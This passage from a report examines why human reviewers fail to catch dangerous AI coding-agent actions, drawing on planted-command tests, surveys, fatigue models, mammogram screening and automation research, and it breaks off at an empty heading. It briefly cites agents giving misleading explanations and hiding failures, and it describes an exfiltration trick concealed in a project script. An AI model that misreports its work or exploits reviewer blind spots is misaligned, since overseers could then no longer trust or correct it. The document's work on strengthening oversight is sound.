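To test whether people notice dangerous requests, researchers need requests they know are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was measuring their approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

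Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier prompts.

Fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failure, although the decline has attracted attention as evidence of it. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. If everyone had refused at the early rate, about 36 more people would have refused, and about 870 would still have approved. Those people may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from previous work, failed to understand the command, or seen no reason to protect a test environment, none of which shorter sessions would fix.

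It's also uncertain how much of the decline is due to fatigue. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% describe different people, not the same people early and late in a session. Anthropic doesn't say that it randomly assigned when the command appeared or how many prompts came first. People who click quickly will tend to get through more prompts, and they might have missed the command whenever it appeared.

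The overall refusal rate was 13.6%, so if no other group refused more than 17% of the time, at most about 300 testers had seen 50 or more prompts, and about 15 of them refused. The difference in refusal rates is probably too big to be chance, unless this late group was far smaller, but it may partly reflect a difference between fast and slow clickers.

Anthropic published the overall figure in its announcement that automated review would become the default for most individual and team plans, so a poor human result supported the company's decision. The announcement doesn't list the planted commands, so it's hard to judge whether the danger would have been clear to the testers. It's also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. The text calls them "paid professional testers", but the caption of the chart, which the software developer Simon Willison described on his blog, calls them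 "paid developers".

The testers were also not working on their own code. A developer who could lose the only copy of a database has much more reason to read a request than someone paid to complete a task in an artificial environment. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands that developers catch at work, although the true share would have to be several times higher to be reassuring.

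The experiment's most important limit as evidence about selective escalation is that nearly all the prompts were benign. Claude Code used fixed rules to decide when to prompt. A tester who had answered 50 prompts had probably seen nothing worth refusing, and the next prompt looked no different. With the strict filter from the running example, one case in four would be dangerous, and reviewers would learn to expect such cases. The experiment doesn't test whether they would read that queue more carefully.

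### What developers say they do

Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default.

Much of this care depends on the request. About three-quarters (76.6%) said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Reading some requests more closely than others works only if the dangerous ones look unusual. A third admitted to becoming less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

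A larger survey found that developers who check an agent's code don't necessarily check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven kinds of action without close review. For each kind, a minority said "often" or "very often", from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. But 64% gave one of those answers for at least one kind. The figure was 61% among developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance.

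Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of any. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to think warnings would help, though it doesn't mean that awareness makes people careless.

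Developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line record of changes to the code, were less likely to approve requests without careful review for four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before approving. The link may also arise because careful people are more likely to inspect diffs.

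Both surveys rely on volunteers' self-reports, and people tend to overstate their diligence. Wu and colleagues also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished implausibly fast. The surveys are therefore evidence that many developers intend to read certain requests carefully, but not that they do so.

Developers who approve requests without reading them may still supervise the agent in other ways. In an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, experienced users were more likely to let the agent run without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often (reported in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*). *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real users' coding sessions, found that people often interrupt just as the agent moves from planning to execution. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watch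 the agent's output and step in when needed. Their usual reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a bad approach (54%), while 34% had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command.

This kind of supervision can catch an agent heading in the wrong direction, but can easily miss a single dangerous step in a sensible plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. Developers who rely on the plan in this way have little reason to read the individual commands.

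### When bad requests are common

A browser game provides some evidence that people can recognise dangerous commands when they are looking for them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 plays of the game and 409,000 decisions. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and about 34% of the commands are threats. They missed about a third of the threats overall, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the computer.

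Players therefore caught about 88% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the "clearly dangerous" ones. The commands and the people were different, and players of a security game know they are looking for threats. Still, the gap is large enough that most of the testers probably missed dangerous commands because they weren't looking for them, not because they couldn't recognise them.

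The players' vigilance led them to block safe commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files, a routine step. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Even in the game, miss rates rose towards the end of a session, although the author notes that players may have been rushing as time ran out.

Some threats could not be recognized by reading the command alone. The most-missed command, `npm run analyze`, looks like a routine check, but what it does depends on a script stored in the project. In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. The agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed the script, yet 64.7% of players approved it. Across three commands of this type, players missed 52.5% of the threats, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that steal data or run hostile code.

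*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to testing selective escalation. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of everyday tasks. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group decided on all 18 actions. Another group decided on only ten, including all seven cases of overreach, because a model had already allowed eight harmless actions. The selective queue thus had a precision of 70%, compared with 39% for the full one.

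Greater precision did not lead to better decisions. People who saw everything blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and people who saw the selective queue blocked 53.9%. They don't seem to have rushed: dividing the average total time by the number of requests gives about 12 seconds per request in the selective queue and 8 in the full one. (Some of that difference may arise because the selective queue contained a larger share of doubtful requests.)

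Many of the approvals were probably deliberate. More than 80% of people in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the blocking rates were about 68% and 60%. Participants also spent only a couple of minutes making decisions, and even the full queue contained far more overreach than a coding agent's prompts are likely to. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about fatigue or rare dangers. It does suggest that people who are shown the right cases, with time to consider them, can still approve actions that the filter's designer expects them to refuse.

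A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Unlike many Claude Code users, they rarely gave blanket permission. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "allow" for 10. But when the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreach. Overall, the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on every action. The results don't show why. All three groups reported similarly high control, so asking people how well they were supervising the assistant would not have revealed the difference.

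## How many cases to send to reviewers

The best escalation rate depends on how fast reviewers' accuracy falls as their workload grows. Two papers from 2026 assume a particular decline and work out what follows from it. Studies of people reading mammograms suggest the real decline can be much smaller, so an organisation needs to measure it in its own reviewers.

### A formula for a tiring reviewer

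Turan defines a reviewer's reliability, which is the chance that they stop a dangerous action when they see it, as

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(r_{\min},\ 1 - \text{slope} \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\big).$$

The load $\ell$ is the number of cases the reviewer has handled, including the current one. The capacity $C$ is the number they can handle before they start to tire. Each case after that lowers their reliability by the slope, until it reaches a floor, $r_{\min}$.

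Turan uses a slope of 0.02 and a floor of 0.2. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches everything in the first 50 cases. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further case, reaching 80% at the 60th and staying at 20% from the 90th onwards.

Suppose that one person reviews the whole queue in the running example, and that the dangerous actions are spread evenly through it.

| | Strict filter | Broad filter |
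|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 60 | 400 |
| Average reliability | 98% | 34% |
| Dangerous actions in the queue | 15 | 19 |
| Reviewer misses | 0.3 | 12.6 |
| Filter misses | 5 | 1 |
| Dangerous actions that get through | 5.3 | 13.6 |

With the strict filter, the reviewer tires only during the last ten cases. With the broad filter, they read 311 of the 400 cases at their lowest reliability, and more than twice as many dangerous actions get through.

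The broad filter could still be safer with a different curve. The strict filter leads to about 14.7 catches, so reviewers of the broad queue would have to catch at least that many of its 19 dangerous actions, which requires an average reliability above about 78%. If the floor were 0.8 instead of 0.2, only 4.3 dangerous actions would get through with the broad filter. It would also be safer with the original floor if the reviewer could handle about 275 cases before tiring. The comparison therefore depends mostly on the floor and the capacity, and nobody has measured either for people who review agents' actions.

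The organisation could also use the broad filter without exhausting anyone by adding reviewers. Under the formula, eight reviewers with 50 cases each would catch all 19 dangerous actions. Two reviewers would be enough to catch all 15 in the strict queue, so the organisation would be paying for six more people to catch four more dangerous actions a day.

Sorting the queue by risk is cheaper. If one reviewer reads the 60 cases that the strict filter would have escalated and then the other 340, about 4.4 dangerous actions get through, fewer than with the strict filter. In this model, extra cases do harm only when the reviewer reads them before dangerous ones. But sorting works only if the cases can wait, and a coding agent stops working until someone answers.

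### Turan's simulation

Turan applied the formula to 125 coding-agent actions. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases and a language model scored the rest. Turan then simulated different thresholds and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the filter allowed them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

With a reviewer capacity of 50, the best threshold escalated 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when everything was escalated. With a capacity of 10, the best threshold escalated 64% and let 56% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 69% for full escalation. In this simulation, raising the reviewer's capacity from 10 to 50 prevented more misses than using the best threshold instead of escalating everything.

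Turan acknowledges that the shape of this result follows from the assumed curve. When the filter escalates every case, all the misses come from the reviewer. The formula alone gives a miss rate of about 36% for 125 cases if the dangerous ones are evenly spread, close to the simulated 39%. The simulation shows that more review can make a system less safe if reviewers tire in this way. It doesn't test whether they do, and Turan proposes a study with real reviewers to find out.

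The best rates of 64% and 72% are also a poor guide to everyday use. Turan chose mostly difficult actions and counted 83 of the 125 as dangerous, including 52 that only needed approval. A filter has to escalate most cases to be useful when 66% of them are dangerous, but not when only 2% are.

Turan calls the curve optimistic because a fresh reviewer in the model never makes a mistake. The testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session. If reviewers stop that few dangerous cases when they are fresh, shortening the queue can't make them reliable.

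### A filter that keeps track of workload

A filter with a fixed threshold applies the same standard to a reviewer's first case and their hundredth. FALCON, a method Zhang and colleagues proposed in April 2026, factors in the reviewer's workload each time it assigns a case.

The system bases each choice on the case itself and $\rho$, the number of cases the person has already decided in the session. This number rises by one only when the system defers a case to the person. Each deferral therefore affects how well the person will do on later cases, so the system may keep a fairly hard case for itself to save the person for harder ones. It learns when to do this by trial and error, with a reward for each correct decision, whether the person or the AI made it.

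The person's accuracy follows a curve with a warm-up and a decline:

$$w(\rho)=\begin{cases} w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\hat\rho L}\right)^2 & \text{up to } \rho=\hat\rho L,\\[2ex] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{\,k(\rho-\bar\rho L)}} & \text{after that.}\end{cases}$$

Accuracy starts at $w_0$, rises to $w_{\text{peak}}$ and eventually falls towards $w_{\text{base}}$. $L$ is the number of cases in a session, $\hat\rho$ is the fraction of $L$ at which accuracy peaks, $\bar\rho$ is the fraction at which it has fallen halfway from $w_{\text{peak}}$ to $w_{\text{base}}$, and $k$ sets how steeply it falls. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% over the first ten cases the person decides. It falls to 85% after 75 cases and about 72% after 100.

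Developers also give FALCON a budget, a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases the person decides. Training penalizes the system for going outside these limits, and the penalty grows the longer it stays outside them. For example, the researchers set the person's limits at 55% and 65% to have the AI decide about 40% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images. Their score is roughly a method's average accuracy across all possible escalation rates. On everyday pictures in 100 categories, FALCON scored 74.0 and the best earlier method scored 71.0. On the other three sets (colon tissue, mouse bone and photographs labelled by emotion), FALCON led by 0.9 to 1.5 points. The researchers also varied the fatigue curve on the everyday pictures, training every method for the curve used to test it. FALCON then led by 0.8 points with little fatigue,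 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue.

These results show that tracking fatigue helps when fatigue follows a known kind of curve, but all the people in the benchmark were simulated. A simulated person gives the right answer with probability $w(\rho)$ and otherwise picks a wrong category at random, regardless of how hard the picture is. On the everyday pictures, their accuracy eventually falls to between 40% and 50%, while the AI's is 65%. Late in a session, a method that detects the decline is therefore almost certain to do better by leaving the decision to the AI.

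The paper does include a check against human data. In a 1997 study of mammogram reading, the share of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and the paper applies this decline to simulated readers of the colon images. FALCON again did best. The check makes the assumed curve more plausible, but no real person decided any of the deferred cases.

FALCON is also harder to use for approval requests. When it stops deferring, a classifier that is right fairly often makes the decision, but when an approval filter stops escalating, the action usually runs unchecked. A tired reviewer who catches 20% of dangerous actions is still better than no reviewer, so it makes sense to relieve them only if an automated reviewer or a default refusal can take over.

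### What happened in breast screening

Breast screening offers a much better test of fatigue than either simulation, because researchers have records of more than a million real cases and know which women turned out to have cancer. In England, two trained readers independently examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35 women, and each decide whether to recall her for further tests.

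If two readers become less alert during a batch and read it in the same order, both will be least alert for the same women. Reversing the order for one of them should give every case at least one fairly fresh reader. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested this in a randomised trial at 46 screening centres, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women.

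Reversing the order made no detectable difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they read in the same order. Earlier records had led the researchers to hope that reversing the order would detect one more cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, so a benefit of that size is unlikely.

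The researchers then looked at individual readers and found almost identical odds of detecting cancer at the first and 40th cases in a batch. But the share of women they recalled fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% by the 40th case. Since readers still found about as many cancers, the lower recall rate mainly spared healthy women unnecessary tests.

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to appear. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's records to study longer periods. Many readers had gone straight from one batch to the next, so the researchers counted cases since the reader's last break of at least 20 minutes. They again found no significant fall in cancer detection, this time over as many as 200 cases. Recall rates fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and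 the average time per case from 74 seconds to 55.

The study's finding of no significant fall in the detection rate doesn't rule out a moderate one. Its estimate for each five additional cases, compounded over 200 cases, gives a fall of about 8%, and the lower end of its confidence interval gives a fall of about a fifth. Even that is far less than Turan's formula implies. Under the formula, with a capacity of 50, a reviewer would lose four-fifths of their reliability by the 90th case.

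The order of the women probably didn't cause the fall in recall rate, because the rate fell whether readers went through a batch forwards or backwards. It also fell when the researchers compared only sessions of at least a given length, so the fall wasn't just a result of quicker readers choosing longer sessions. But readers could take breaks whenever they liked, and if they stopped when tired, the records would contain little work by tired readers.

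Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers need stronger signs before they recall someone as a session goes on, but don't become worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. In England, where readers recall women on slight suspicion, this change mostly removes false alarms, but elsewhere it may lead readers to miss some cancers. They cite Norwegian records of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women, in which false recalls fell by 19% over the first 100 cases and correct recalls fell by 5%.

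The same change could be more harmful among people who approve an agent's actions. They already accept nearly everything, so if they came to need stronger signs of danger before refusing, they would avoid few unnecessary refusals and be more likely to approve dangerous actions. This is a guess about a different kind of work, but it is a reason for studies of fatigue to record wrongly refused actions as well as wrongly approved ones.

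Mammogram readers also have advantages that most reviewers of AI systems lack. They must read at least 5,000 cases a year, take an annual test and compare their performance with that of their peers. Each month, their centres review cancers that appeared between screenings, so readers learn of their mistakes. They also know that some of the women they screen have cancer, although screening detects it in only about 0.8% of them. The results show that people can examine a long run of mostly harmless cases without a large loss of accuracy, but not that an untrained person who gets no feedback can do the same.

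Other findings are mixed. The study of 197 radiologists mentioned earlier found that they correctly cleared fewer healthy cases in the late morning than in the early morning, the opposite of the English pattern. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* reports that when radiologists read a newer type of scan with hundreds of views per woman, the effect of fatigue may depend on their experience. Outside radiology, Ancker and colleagues found no link between clinicians' yearly workload and their acceptance of reminders.

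How fast cases arrive may matter more than their total number. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose performance declined over time when bags came quickly, but showed little sign of decline at low and medium rates. Mammogram readers control their own pace, but plant operators can't choose when an alarm sounds, and have had numerical limits on the pace of their work since the 1990s.

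### Limits on alarms in industrial plants

The best-known limits for refineries and chemical plants come from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), whose guide to alarm systems is known as EEMUA 191. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, set out the limits in its 1999 edition and filled two gaps in the scale with categories of their own, which the table marks with "possibly". (The current edition is the fourth, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).)

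| Alarms per operator in ten minutes | Average in normal operation | First ten minutes after a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly too demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely too demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
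| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Definitely excessive |

ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm management, includes the related idea of an alarm flood. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, draws on both documents to define a flood as a period in which alarms come faster than the operator can manage. For example, a flood might start when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and end when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

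Some research supports the limit of ten, although most of it came after the guide. Reising and two colleagues analysed videos of operators in simulator training and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds to deal with. Earlier work on mental workload had suggested that people should be busy for no more than 80% of the available time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives about a minute per alarm, or ten alarms in ten minutes.

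An experiment with students suggests a similar limit. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that engineering and construction students on a pipeline simulator responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but significantly more slowly at 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015), the published version of this research, recommends no more than one alarm a minute. The experiment tested no rate between ten and 20 alarms in ten minutes, so the students' limit must lie somewhere in that range.

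Neither result shows that people can sustain that pace all day. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, handling ten alarms in ten minutes is possible only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple. Companies in Reising and Montgomery's study also complained that EEMUA's limits don't adjust for the size of the plant or how much of it is automated.

Plants often exceed the limits. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operators' consoles, which probably performed better than most. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, but 24 of the 37 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100. HPOG, an oil and gas group concerned with human performance, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. That averages only two or three alarms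 every ten minutes, so alarms don't have to come in a flood for operators to stop responding.

Over an eight-hour day, the strict filter in the running example produces 1.25 cases every ten minutes and the broad filter 8.3. Under EEMUA's standard for normal operation, the strict filter's rate is manageable and the broad filter's is likely too demanding. Yet the mammogram readers averaged about 69 seconds per case, or nearly nine cases every ten minutes, and showed no clear loss of accuracy after more than an hour.

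The difference probably comes from what else the person has to do. A plant operator has to run the plant and can't choose when alarms arrive, while a mammogram reader only reads mammograms during a session. A developer who answers an agent's requests while writing code is more like the operator, so the lower limits are a sensible starting point for developers. Someone whose whole job is to review cases may be able to handle many more.

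### Setting the threshold

An organisation can use its own data to choose a threshold, starting with an estimate of prevalence. For each threshold it is considering, it needs to know how many cases the filter would escalate and how many of those would be dangerous. It can get the first number by scoring past cases without acting on the scores. To get the second, people have to check a sample of cases from both sides of the threshold.

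The organisation can next use seeded cases to measure the reviewers' catch rate at several loads, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400 cases a day. It should assign the loads at random, so that the fastest reviewers don't end up with the longest queues. At two minutes per case, a reviewer who is busy for 80% of an eight-hour day can properly review at most 192 cases, so time alone rules out loads of 200 and 400.

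The organisation then has to put a price on misses and false alarms. Suppose that a threshold escalates $n$ cases, $d$ of which are dangerous, and that there are $D$ dangerous cases in all the work. If reviewers catch a share $r$ of the dangerous cases in that queue, a miss costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $F$, the total cost is

$$K = M\,(D - r\,d) + F\,(n - d).$$

$F$ should cover the reviewer's time, the delay, and the harm from refusing something that was safe. The best threshold is the one with the lowest $K$.

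In the running example, the strict filter raises 45 false alarms and lets about 5.3 dangerous actions through. The broad filter raises 336 more false alarms, and whether they are worth it depends on how many dangerous actions its reviewers catch.

| Catch rate in the broad queue | Dangerous actions that get through | Fewer than with the strict filter | Extra false alarms per miss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
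| 100% | 1.0 | 4.3 | 79 |
| 95% | 2.0 | 3.3 | 101 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 2.4 | 141 |
| 85% | 3.9 | 1.4 | 236 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 0.5 | 707 |
| 75% | 5.8 | None | No benefit |

If reviewers catch 90%, the broad filter is worth using only if a miss is more than 141 times as bad as a false alarm. If they catch 80%, a miss has to be about 700 times as bad. So the organisation needs a fairly precise estimate of the catch rate before it chooses the broad filter, unless misses are so bad that almost any reduction is worthwhile.

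Turan gives a false alarm a weight of 1, a missed action that needed approval 5, and one that should have been blocked 50. At 50 to 1, the strict filter has a lower weighted error total in the running example, even if reviewers of the broad queue never make a mistake. On Turan's own set of actions, the same weights favoured escalating almost everything, in a calculation that left out fatigue. The main reason for the difference is prevalence, which was 66% in that set and is 2% in the running example. An organisation that copies another's threshold, or tests its filter on a collection of unusually dangerous cases, can easily end up with the wrong escalation rate.

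Once the new threshold is in use, the organisation should measure the catch rate again. Changing the threshold affects both how many cases reviewers read and how often they see a dangerous one, so the earlier measurements may no longer apply. They may also no longer apply if the agent or its work changes. If the new catch rate differs much from the one used in the calculation, the organisation should work out the costs again and adjust the threshold.

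## What reviewers lose when they do not follow the work

A rested reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a dangerous action because they don't know what led up to it. A shorter queue won't fix this, and may even leave them knowing less. For more than forty years, human-factors researchers have worried about people who come late to automated work. But most of their evidence is about operators who watch a machine and then take over from it, while someone who reviews escalated cases may never have watched the machine at all.

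### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers tend to see the operator as unreliable, so they automate as much of the job as they can. The operator keeps whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which in practice means checking that the automation is working and stepping in when it isn't. An escalation queue has a similar origin, because it holds the cases that developers didn't trust the system to decide alone.

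The operator has to know the current state of the process to step in well. Someone who runs a plant by hand already has this knowledge, which is more than a set of readings. Bainbridge described it as the results of earlier predictions and decisions, which the operator remembers for later use. An operator might know, for example, that a tank is filling slowly because they partly closed a valve ten minutes ago. This knowledge takes time to build. According to Bainbridge, operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to a failure in an automated plant has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

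The task is also harder than usual. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and if the fault is unusual, they need to take unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that operators need to be more skilled and less busy than average at this moment. But automation has left them with less practice and less knowledge of what is going on.

Bainbridge thought people could not solve this by watching the automation continuously. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. Claude Code's auto mode could have a similar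 effect, since a person hears about blocked actions only after several of them.

Bainbridge also described conditions that make the problem smaller. Operators who deal with alarms throughout the day think about the process as part of their normal work, so they stay familiar with it. This is a point in favour of the broad filter in the running example, provided that reviewers still read its 400 cases. When a failure develops within seconds and without warning, having followed the process does not help, and Bainbridge thought such failures needed a reliable automatic response.

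*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument that gives no figures for how much worse people do when they intervene late. Researchers still needed a way to measure what the operator had lost.

### Three levels of awareness

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what is likely to happen. A reviewer can fail at any of these levels when, for example, a coding agent asks to delete a folder called `old_data`.

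At the level of perception, the reviewer may not know what is in the folder. The agent moved a database there an hour ago, but the filter didn't escalate that step, and the request shows only the folder's name.

Another reviewer knows the folder contains the database but misunderstands its importance, assuming it is a spare copy. The agent deleted the original after moving it, so the folder now holds the only working version.

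A third reviewer knows all of this and approves anyway, because someone could restore the database from last night's backup. They don't foresee that tonight's backup will be empty and will overwrite last night's. This is an error of projection, and a list of the folder's contents wouldn't have prevented it.

Failures of understanding are easy to overlook because the person has seen the right information. Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have mistaken the automation's mode and set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they intended an angle of 3.3 degrees. Approval requests can be similarly ambiguous. A command that clears a database is routine in a test environment and disastrous in a live one, though its text may be identical in both.

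### What happens when the automation fails

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested whether lost awareness explains why people struggle to take over when automation fails. People did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach decisions. They kept different amounts of control over the decisions, and at some point the system failed. People with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people understand less of a situation because they watch a system make decisions instead of making their own.

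If that explanation is right, a log of everything the agent has done may not give reviewers the understanding they would have gained by doing the work. However, the people in the experiment had to resume a task, and the harm identified was slower decisions, which matter more for a pilot than for a reviewer whose agent stops and waits.

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them co-wrote. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, including Endsley and Kiris's, that compared different degrees of automation (DOA). The degree of automation is higher when a system takes over more stages of a task or needs less human involvement in each. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation improves results while it works but makes them worse when it fails, just as a taller tree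 falls harder.

The meta-analysis used rank correlations, where +1 means an outcome rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means it had no consistent direction.

| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
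| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, although the one for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. Endsley and Kiris's experiment is one of the strongest cases, with correlations of −0.84 for both awareness and performance after the failure. Its participants lost track of the task even though they reported no clear difference in workload.

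These correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each study and treated differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. A small but reliable drop in performance therefore counts as much as a large one.

The evidence on awareness is also less consistent than the average suggests. Awareness fell with more automation in five studies, showed no relationship in four and rose in two. One of the two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which Endsley wrote with David Kaber. The meta-analysis also counted some errors, such as following bad advice from the automation, as signs of poor awareness, which makes it harder to say that poor awareness caused the errors.

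One of its results seems especially relevant to AI agents. The researchers separately analyzed six experiments that compared automation that only provides information with automation that also chooses what to do. The correlation between more automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, which suggests that people cope much worse once they stop choosing the actions. Coding agents go well beyond that point, choosing their own actions and carrying out most of them alone. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the correlation rests on very little data.

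### The dispute over realistic work

Most participants in these experiments were students doing simplified tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the same predictions with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation improved their situation awareness and made no detectable difference to their workload or to how well they handled failures.

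Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the laboratory findings to complex work. In an earlier exchange with Kaber, they had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers can't predict how people will perform in a complex system by extending results from simple ones. On that view, researchers should expect the nuclear result, and more student experiments wouldn't change that.

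Wickens and colleagues replied that the study hadn't tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns failures of the automation. In the simulator, a valve in the plant failed to close while the computer support kept working. A system that helps people manage faults could easily help them with a faulty valve. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show the trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures.

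They also objected to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment, not whether they knew what those readings were. An operator may know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues also noted that only eight crews took part in each condition, which may be too few to detect a difference in how they handled failures. When asked about being out of the loop, the operators gave answers that fitted the lumberjack effect.

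The objection about the valve is the most serious because it changes what the study is about. The small number of crews could explain why Jamieson and Skraaning found no difference in performance, but not why awareness rose. The operators' ratings are weak counterevidence, since people may report the problems they expect automation to cause. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider it an open question whether the effect holds in real workplaces.

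An escalation queue can contain both kinds of failure. If an agent escalates a case because a server has crashed, and describes the crash accurately, the reviewer is in much the same position as the nuclear crews. The assistant is working and the fault is elsewhere, so the reviewer may do well. If the agent has instead misread its instructions and wants to delete the wrong folder, the assistant itself has failed, and the laboratory results are the closer comparison. In that case the reviewer may also depend on the agent to explain what happened. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading explanations of their behaviour or concealed failures in their reports.

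It's also hard to prove that a particular mistake came from lost awareness. Skraaning and Jamieson (2018) describe a 2009 experiment in which automation brought a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to 50% power while operators stepped in to deal with system failures, an arrangement close to selective escalation. To identify out-of-the-loop problems, the researchers combined measures of awareness and performance with an expert's live judgements, video, simulator logs and interviews. They then narrowed the candidates from possible to probable to true events, and didn't count an event because of a poor decision alone.

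### How long it takes to catch up

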